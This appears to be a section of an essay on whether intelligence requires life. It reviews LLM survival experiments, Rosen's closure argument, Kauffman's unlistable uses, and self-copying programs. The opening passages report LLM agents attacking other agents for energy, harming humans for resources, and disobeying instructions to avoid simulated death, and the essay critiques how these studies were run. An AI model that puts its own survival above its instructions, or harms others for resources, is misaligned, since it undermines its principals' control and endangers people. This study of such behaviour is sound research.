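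One test placed two agents side by side, each with 20 units of energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Adding one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%.

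In another test, agents had instructions to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. With a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models absorb survival-oriented habits that are common in human writing. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They don't report the number of trials, but all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so 83.3% may mean five trials out of six. If so, a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o's two results would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The fall between those results also suggests that GPT-4o was partly continuing a familiar kind of story, in which starving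 characters fight. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour when they used milder words for killing, but they kept the statement that agents die.

In the treasure test, even the models that always complied got only about 7 squares north through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. The test therefore also can't distinguish an agent that turned back to preserve itself from one that turned back because it had worked out that it couldn't collect the treasure if it died, which is Omohundro's explanation.

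Later studies built similar worlds with different rules, so they are not exact replications:

- Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, ran another version of Sugarscape with GPT-4o-mini, ten times for each setting. Its agents attacked in only 1.0% to 1.4% of the cases where they had a neighbour within reach, although the instructions told them that genetic difference increases aggression. GPT-4o-mini had not attacked in the two-agent test either.
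- Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a smaller grid and raised the amount of food they needed each turn from 2 to 7. Attacks fell from about 80 to 19, mostly because the agents died sooner. As a share of all actions, attacks went from roughly 12% to 9%. Most settings had a single run.
- *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) let agents gain resources by harming humans. Some models did so up to 36 times in one simulation, even when resources were plentiful, and others almost never did.
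- *TerraLingua* (2026) told agents how much energy and lifetime they had left. In one exchange, an agent took energy from another, which took some back and called it self-defence.

Scarcity did not reliably make agents more aggressive in these studies, and harm also occurred where survival was not in question. Behaviour depended heavily on the model and the wording. A drive to survive like the one in animals should be steadier than this, and should not weaken when someone mentions that the situation is a game. The models seem to have learned how a creature in danger behaves, and they apply this in some settings but not in others.

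### Whether something has to be at stake

For those who base intelligence on life, every formula so far leaves out the physical consequences of failing to survive. When a real animal gets too far from its set point, its body begins to break down, including whatever was tracking the set point. A simulated animal's blood sugar is a number in a computer's memory, and a language model that "dies" in a grid world answers its next request as usual.

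The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers should build machines that are vulnerable to damage. Most robots are rigid and tough, and few of their parts can sense damage. Man and Damasio suggested soft materials that can tear or overheat, with sensors throughout, and a controller that has to keep the body within safe limits. The machine's actions could then improve or worsen its internal state, and it could judge events by their effect on that state. They expected this to lead to something like feelings, and to more flexible behaviour.

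*Need is All You Need* (2022), which they wrote with Hartmut Neven, tested part of the idea in software. A neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits it accepted raised or lowered its learning rate. A mistake could therefore damage its ability to learn later. When the experimenters kept changing which label belonged to which image, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and the advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest. This is evidence that vulnerability can be useful. But the vulnerable part was a learning rate, which a programmer could also adjust by a direct rule, and the experiment didn't involve a soft body.

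*The Energy Society* (2026) gives language-model agents a limited energy budget. Every piece of text an agent produces uses some of it, including any lengthy reasoning about how to save energy, and the agent stops operating when it runs out. This comes closer to a real stake than the grid worlds do, because the agent's own computation uses up the budget. Even so, the experimenter could refill the budget by changing a number, and the paper uses "survival" only as an analogy.

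Ma and Narayanan think a hard enough digital goal could take the place of survival. A program that had to keep a business solvent for fifty years would face scarcity, surprise and irreversible mistakes even without a body. If intelligence is the ability to deal with such things, it doesn't matter whether failure would destroy the program or only bankrupt the business.

A vulnerable body does add one thing that a written goal lacks, which is exposure to dangers nobody wrote down. A designer can list battery charge and temperature among the things to protect, but not every way a machine can fail. If a leak slowly corrodes the processor, the robot's behaviour changes even if the formula doesn't mention corrosion. Orseau and Ring's last equation allows for this, because in it the world computes the agent, but someone still has to specify what their measure counts as survival, such as the heart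 pattern. The robot also has no motive to avoid corrosion unless some internal signal responds to it.

Animals depend on such signals too. A hungry animal has to decide whether to keep eating before the meal reaches its blood, so in Keramati and Gutkin's theory it estimates the benefit from taste and smell. Very tasty food can make this estimate too high, and the animal then overeats even when this is bad for its survival. Having a life to lose doesn't guarantee that an animal's drives protect it, and in this respect it is more like a robot with a badly chosen reward than the argument from stakes suggests.

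## Whether the obstacle is one of principle

Some theorists think that better formulas won't help, because no algorithm can capture what living things do. The biologist Robert Rosen argued that an organism's parts make one another in a loop that has no computable model. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2022 that organisms keep finding new uses for things, and that nobody could list those uses in advance. If either argument is right, no program can capture a system that rebuilds itself to stay alive.

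### Rosen's three maps

Rosen's book *Life Itself* (1991) begins with two ways of answering the question "why?". When someone squares 3, the result is 9 partly because of the input, 3, and partly because of the rule, squaring. Rosen borrowed Aristotle's terms and called the input the material cause and the rule the efficient cause. Nothing within the solar system explains why a planet obeys the law of gravity, but a cell can contain a certain enzyme because other parts of the cell made it.

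Rosen described a cell with three maps, which are rules that turn an input into an output:

Metabolism: f(A) = B

Repair: Φ(B) = f

Replication: B(f) = Φ

In Rosen's model of the cell, metabolism (f) turns food (A) into the cell's chemicals (B). Enzymes wear out, so a repair process (Φ) uses B to make f again. Φ also has to be made, but if another process made it, that process would need a maker too, and so on without end. Rosen avoided this regress by having B, which the cell already produces, make Φ. So f makes B, B makes Φ, and Φ makes f, all inside the cell, though the food comes from outside. He called this closure to efficient causation and considered it the defining property of life.

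Giving B this second role is the least secure step. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) finds that it doesn't follow from the rest of Rosen's set-up and has to be assumed. The step is also biologically odd. If Φ roughly corresponds to nucleic acids such as DNA, the third equation means the cell makes them out of enzymes, whereas real cells use enzymes to make them from other materials.

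Rosen concluded that a system of this kind has no computable model. He assumed that one exists and derived an endless regress. In a computable model, he argued, each role a component plays must belong to a separate piece. The B that metabolism produces and the B that makes Φ would then be two pieces, and something would have to make the second one. That maker would have to be split in the same way. Setting out all the pieces would take forever, and Rosen counted a process as computable only if a machine can finish it in a finite number of steps.

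### Three programs that write one another

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) reply in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* by solving Rosen's equations in the lambda calculus, a notation for computable functions. The same expression can be a function in one place, an input in another and an output in a third, as B has to be.

Putting the first and third equations into the second leaves one unknown:

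f = ((fA)f)(fA)

where fA means "f applied to A". The right-hand side is a function of f, so the problem is to find something that this function leaves unchanged, called a fixed point. (The number 2 is the fixed point of "halve it and add 1".) The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that produces a fixed point for any function. If G stands for the function on the right-hand side, then f = YG solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from it. Mossio and colleagues also solve the slightly different equations that Rosen used in his own proof.

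Mossio and colleagues' solution is a finite string of symbols, but it is a poor model of an organism. A computer evaluating f would replace it with ((fA)f)(fA), then replace the first f in that, and so on without ever reaching a result. They offer the solution only as proof that solutions exist, and recommend looking for others that consist of three programs, each of which writes the next.

In the simplest case, f ignores its input and prints the text of B, B prints the text of Φ, and Φ prints the text of f. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. Running f on A gives B, running Φ on B gives f, and running B on f gives Φ, so all three of Rosen's equations hold. Each program stops when it has finished printing. Only the cycle goes on forever, and a model of an organism should be able to run for as long as the organism lives. A program that simulates a planet's orbit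 also has no natural last step, and that does not make the orbit uncomputable.

The requirement that everything must halt is therefore one disputed premise, and it looks weak. But the three programs also pose a problem for Rosen's definition of life, because they satisfy his equations without using energy, wearing out or doing anything except print. If they count as valid examples, the equations are far too broad to define life.

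### Whether a model needs its own makers

A defender of Rosen can say that the three programs don't count, because none of them makes the computer that runs it. In a Turing machine, the idealised computer of the theory, only the reading head acts, and the programs are marks on a tape. Mossio and colleagues accept this point. They write that life "is definitely not computable" in the sense that nobody has built a Turing machine whose operation produces its own reading head.

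They can accept it because Rosen distinguished between modelling a system and simulating it. In his sense, a model must have efficient causes arranged like those of the system it models. A simulation represents those causes as data, and its only efficient cause is the hardware, which lies outside the simulated system. With that definition, Rosen's conclusion hardly needs a proof, since no ordinary computer manufactures itself. The conclusion also has little to do with whether people can describe an organism formally. Astronomers predict where a planet will be using equations that don't exert gravity. The main dispute is therefore over whether a proper model must share the causal structure of its subject.

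*Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026) defends Rosen by arguing that von Neumann's self-copying machine is an inconsistent model of life because it confuses a universal computer with a universal constructor. A computer turns symbols into other symbols, whereas a constructor builds things from materials. That difference is real, but it is still possible to calculate what a constructor will do.

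Other defenders rely on impredicativity. A definition is impredicative if it picks something out by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey argued in 2006 that systems like Rosen's contain impredicative loops and so can't be computable. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's equations are circular but not impredicative, and that impredicativity wouldn't prove them uncomputable anyway. System F, a logical system that influenced the design of programming languages, is impredicative, and everything it defines is computable. By 2008 Chemero and Turvey agreed that impredicative systems aren't necessarily uncomputable. Jaeger and colleagues still describe an organism's causes as "collectively impredicative" in arguing that agency isn't computational, so that part of their case needs other support.

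Rosen's proof is still disputed. *Integral Biomathics* reports that some critics reject it because the machines he contrasted with organisms don't match realistic artificial life, while his followers say these critics have misread him. María Luz Cárdenas and her colleagues take a middle position in *Closure to efficient causation, computability and artificial life* (2010). They consider it uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts (substances, such as enzymes, that speed up a reaction without being used up), and trace the confusion to the logic by which Rosen closed the loop.

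Conditions inside a cell are turbulent, and a digital simulation of a chaotic process can drift from the real one because it rounds its numbers. Mossio and colleagues suspect that a full model of life may turn out to be uncomputable for reasons of this sort, but admit that nobody has a formal argument for this.

### A chemical network that keeps itself going

Some of the same researchers as in the 2010 paper tested closure by building a small example. Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, simulated a network with three kinds of food, S, T and U, and three reactions:

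- S and T join to make ST, with STU as the catalyst.
- ST and U join to make STU, with SU as the catalyst.
- S and U join to make SU, with STU as the catalyst.

The network makes both of its catalysts, so it is closed in roughly Rosen's sense. ST, STU and SU all decay, and the simulation tracks their concentrations with the kind of ordinary differential equations that chemists use for any set of reactions.

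If the decay is slow enough, the network has two stable states. In one it runs indefinitely, and in the other it has stopped. It needs a starting dose to get running. At one decay rate, 0.135 units of STU were enough, and at a higher rate it took 11.46. ST and SU can start the network together but not alone, because neither reacts directly with the food. Once the network was running, the experimenters removed every molecule that contained STU as a catalyst, and the network rebuilt its stock and returned to the same state. If decay became too fast, the network collapsed, and slowing the decay again didn't revive it.

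The network's two stable states followed from the equations without anyone designing them in. It is a good sign when a formal description has such unplanned consequences. In *Size matters*, Piedrafita, Cornish-Bowden and colleagues (2012) added random fluctuations and found that the network could then die out by chance.

The network is much simpler than a cell. It has no membrane, the rates are invented, and the experimenters keep the food supply constant. Piedrafita and colleagues also say that it oversimplifies parts of Rosen's analysis. Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen’s (M,R) system in process algebra*, translated Rosen's diagram into a programming language for biochemistry, and they also discuss how far the result is a genuine instance of what he meant. But anyone who says that closure itself can't be simulated has to explain what these simulations lack besides real molecules.

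### Uses that nobody can list

The argument that Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman put forward doesn't depend on Rosen's loop. Kauffman often illustrates it with a screwdriver. People can use one to drive screws, open a tin of paint, scrape putty off a window or prop a door open. Tied to a stick, it could spear a fish. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The number of uses is indefinite, because it depends on whatever else is around and what somebody needs.
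2. The uses have no natural order, so nobody can work through them one by one as they could with the whole numbers.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Nothing about driving screws implies spearing fish.
4. An algorithm works within a space of possibilities that somebody has fixed in advance.
5. Organisms find new uses all the time, as when evolution turns a swim bladder into a lung or the reverse. No algorithm can therefore do everything that organisms do.

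The first three steps are plausible, but "nobody can list them beforehand" is a different claim from "no program can generate them". Nobody can write down all the whole numbers, yet the instruction "start at 0 and keep adding 1" produces every one of them. A program of a few lines can print every string of letters and spaces, shortest first. "Prop a window open" is 18 characters long, so it appears among the about 6 × 10²⁵ strings of that length. Every use of a screwdriver that anyone could put into words has a definite place on this list.

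The list is useless on its own because nearly all of it is gibberish. The hard part is recognising the strings that describe something that would work. This might be uncomputable, but the argument hasn't shown that it is. Proofs of uncomputability apply to exactly defined sets, such as the set of programs that halt. A computer can list all the halting programs by running every program a little at a time and printing each one that stops, but no procedure can decide in every case whether a program belongs on the list. "The uses of a screwdriver" has no exact definition, so no theorem establishes whether a computer can recognise them.

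A program can also find a use that isn't on its list. Suppose a robot has to prop a window open by 15 centimetres, and its model of the world records the length, stiffness and weight of objects. It can work out that a 20-centimetre screwdriver would do, even if no programmer thought of that use. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that somebody chose to record length, stiffness and weight. If the task were to connect two battery terminals, the robot would need to know that metal conducts electricity, and its model has no way to represent that. This is the problem of relevance again, and it is the strongest part of their case.

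How strong this argument is depends on what counts as a fixed space. A model of every atom in the room would include conductivity and everything else that physics covers. If the laws of physics are computable, whatever an organism does happens within a space that a program could in principle describe. As Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would say, a list of atomic positions doesn't tell anyone which arrangements are useful, and no real agent could search such a space. But people can't search it either, and they still find uses for screwdrivers, so this ability can't consist of searching a complete space.

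There is some evidence about whether programs can do it too. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, though the best human answers were as good or better. Jaeger would call this mimicry. On his account, an algorithm's whole world is its instructions and its data, and any pattern it finds was already "precoded" there, so it can't switch to a new way of looking at a problem. This seems too strong, because something can follow from fixed rules and still be new to everyone. The rule of the Game of Life implies everything that happens on the grid, but it contains no description of gliders, and people discovered them only by running it.

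### Self-maintenance and self-copying under fixed rules

Randall Beer has used the Game of Life to work out what autopoiesis consists of in a world where every detail is known. A lit square stays lit if two or three of its eight neighbours are lit, and a dark square lights up if exactly three are. In papers from 2014 and 2015, he treated each application of the rule as a process that produces a component, and showed that patterns such as the glider are networks of processes that produce one another and maintain their own boundary.

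A block of four lit squares is a still simpler example. Each square has the other three as neighbours, which keep it lit. If something switches one off, the other three light it again at the next step. If something switches off two, the remaining two go dark as well. Like the chemical network, the block makes its own parts, repairs small losses and collapses after large ones.

Beer also sorted the disturbances that the glider could meet from its surroundings into those that destroy it and those it survives. He used its reactions to the second kind to map what Maturana and Varela would call its cognitive domain, roughly the set of differences in the world that affect it. Two people who followed his procedure would get the same map, so it is a formal description of a self-producing system, in a world where everything is computable. Critics can fairly object that the glider doesn't produce the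 rule, which never wears out. An organism doesn't produce the laws of chemistry either, but it does produce its enzymes, and the glider has nothing that corresponds to them.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked in 2024 whether self-copying could arise without a designer. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 short programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values were instructions, so a typical program contained two or three. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated the halves. While running, the joined program could overwrite any part of itself. Nobody scored the programs or selected the best.

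For a long time little happened. Then, in about 40% of runs, a program that copied itself over its partner appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over the population. This happened even without random mutations, because the programs were already altering one another. So self-rewriting came first and produced something that persists. However, the researchers had supplied an instruction that copies a single byte, and in one very simple language they never saw a self-copier arise. A copier also persists only as a lineage. It does not repair a damaged copy, so it survives more like a gene than an animal.

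### Adding time to Rosen's diagrams

Rosen's maps don't represent time, so his three equations hold all at once, which is partly why they seem to require each part to exist before itself. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, points out that the argument for uncomputability assumes that a model of an organism can leave out time and material. Enactivists, who sometimes cite Rosen, shouldn't accept either omission.

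With a clock, the second equation might become

f(tomorrow) = Φ(today) applied to B(today)

and similarly for the others. Today's repair machinery makes tomorrow's enzymes, and the circle turns into a spiral. The regress disappears as long as there is something to start from, and every cell starts with enzymes that it inherited from its parent.

Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson develop this idea in *A Matter of Time* (June 2026). They start from Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's later version of Rosen's diagrams, which separates the fabrication of parts from their assembly, and let each part act, decay and return on its own timescale. Removing relations from the full diagram gives weaker kinds of organisation, which help distinguish four conditions that people often confuse. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

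| Condition | What the system does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the structures that keep it going, using matter from outside | A cell replaces worn enzymes |
| Goal-directedness | Acts in ways that favour its own viability | A cell switches to another sugar when glucose runs out |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation | An animal stores food before winter |
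| Open-endedness | Rebuilds the senses, means of action and standards that determine what viability will be | A lineage evolves a receptor for a new food |

A system can be autonomous without being an agent, and the conditions aren't stages that evolution reaches in order. A thermostat holds a steady state but fails the first condition because it doesn't regenerate its metal strip. López-Díaz and Gershenson criticize other theories for being unable to distinguish a cell from a flame or a thermostat, since all three return to a preferred state after a disturbance.

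They want researchers to test each condition separately, and insist that a diagram alone can't show that a real system has the organisation it depicts. Researchers must also measure the system over time and interfere with it experimentally. A biologist could, for example, stop a cell from making one enzyme and record which other parts decline, in what order and how fast. If nothing else changed, that enzyme would not belong to the loop. Such tests are more than most accounts of agency offer, though they are still provisional.

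Open-endedness, the subject of the screwdriver argument, is the hardest condition to state formally. López-Díaz and Gershenson represent an organism as a network of probabilities that changes with its context, its material and its history. If a rule governs how the network changes, the network and the rule together form a larger fixed system, just as a fixed policy π can describe an agent that learns. If no rule governs the changes, two people who apply the theory could disagree about what happens next. A theory of open-endedness can probably specify how to recognise such a change after it has happened, which is useful but falls short of predicting it.

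### Wider notions of computation

Another response is that the two sides only seem to disagree, because critics of computation define it too narrowly. In *Intelligence as Computation*, Brock (2024) argues that digital processing is only one kind of computation, and that analogue circuits, springs, limbs and other mechanical structures also compute. The springy tendons that turn a twisted arm back would therefore be computing too. Brock thinks the usual contrast between brain and body is left over from the belief that mind and matter are separate. In this view, a computer chip is as physical as a leg, so every intelligence has some sort of body, and the useful question is which kind of computation performs which task.

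Dodig-Crnkovic (2020), in *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI*, goes further and treats all of nature as a network of computations that produce each state from the one before according to physical laws. A bacterium's metabolism and swimming then count as a simple form of cognition. Alan Turing proposed in 1952 that reacting chemicals could produce the spots and stripes on animal skins, and Dodig-Crnkovic describes these reactions as computation, which Turing did not.

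This settles the dispute over wording, since anyone who talks this way can say both "cells compute" and "cells make themselves". But the original question remains in another form, and Brock and Dodig-Crnkovic answer it differently. Brock holds that all kinds of computation have the same power in principle and differ only in how easily they solve particular problems. If so, a digital program could work out anything that a body does, given enough time. Dodig-Crnkovic cites work claiming that a whole brain needs computation beyond that of a Turing machine. An analogue machine that handled numbers with infinite precision could exceed a Turing machine, but real devices are noisy, and nobody has shown that brains exceed one.

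If every physical process is a computation, a falling stone computes too, so this wider notion of computation can't define intelligence. Brock acknowledges this and expects intelligent computation to rely on special principles, most of which researchers have yet to identify.

### Simulating a faculty and having it

The philosopher John Searle remarked in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use this distinction between simulating something and producing it to argue against the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness. They think consciousness depends on a metabolism or something physically like it, and don't rule out that engineers could build one. In their view, adding cameras and motors to a computer wouldn't help, because the sensors turn light and pressure into numbers, the program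 handles only the numbers, and somebody outside the system has decided what they stand for.

Their argument is about consciousness, and it doesn't automatically extend to intelligence, because only some simulations have the real property of the thing they simulate. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator gives correct sums, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. The difference depends on whether the property concerns what happens to information or what happens to some material.

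Self-rewriting is mostly of the first kind. A program that alters its own code inside a simulated computer has really altered it, and the copiers that Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues found really do copy themselves. Survival is more like the storm. When the simulated chemical network replaces its catalysts, it makes no actual molecules, and the computer would run just as well if the network died. Embodied feedback falls in between. A simulated arm can't lift a real cup, but a controller that learns to use one can sometimes lift real cups with a real arm.

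The arguments against computation divide in a similar way. Searle's point, and Bishop and Nasuto's, is about having a faculty and doesn't rule out simulating one. The same is true of Jaeger's charge of mimicry, since he allows that algorithms may imitate particular abilities and even outdo people at them. Rosen's argument covers both, because he required a model to have the organisation it represents. It is persuasive about having that organisation, since a computer doesn't build itself, but the lambda calculus and the chemical network are strong evidence against it as a claim about simulation. Only the argument from unlistable uses is directly about description. According to that argument, no fixed set of variables is enough even to represent what organisms will do. This gives good reason to expect that any particular model will miss something, but it doesn't prove that another model couldn't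 capture what was missed.
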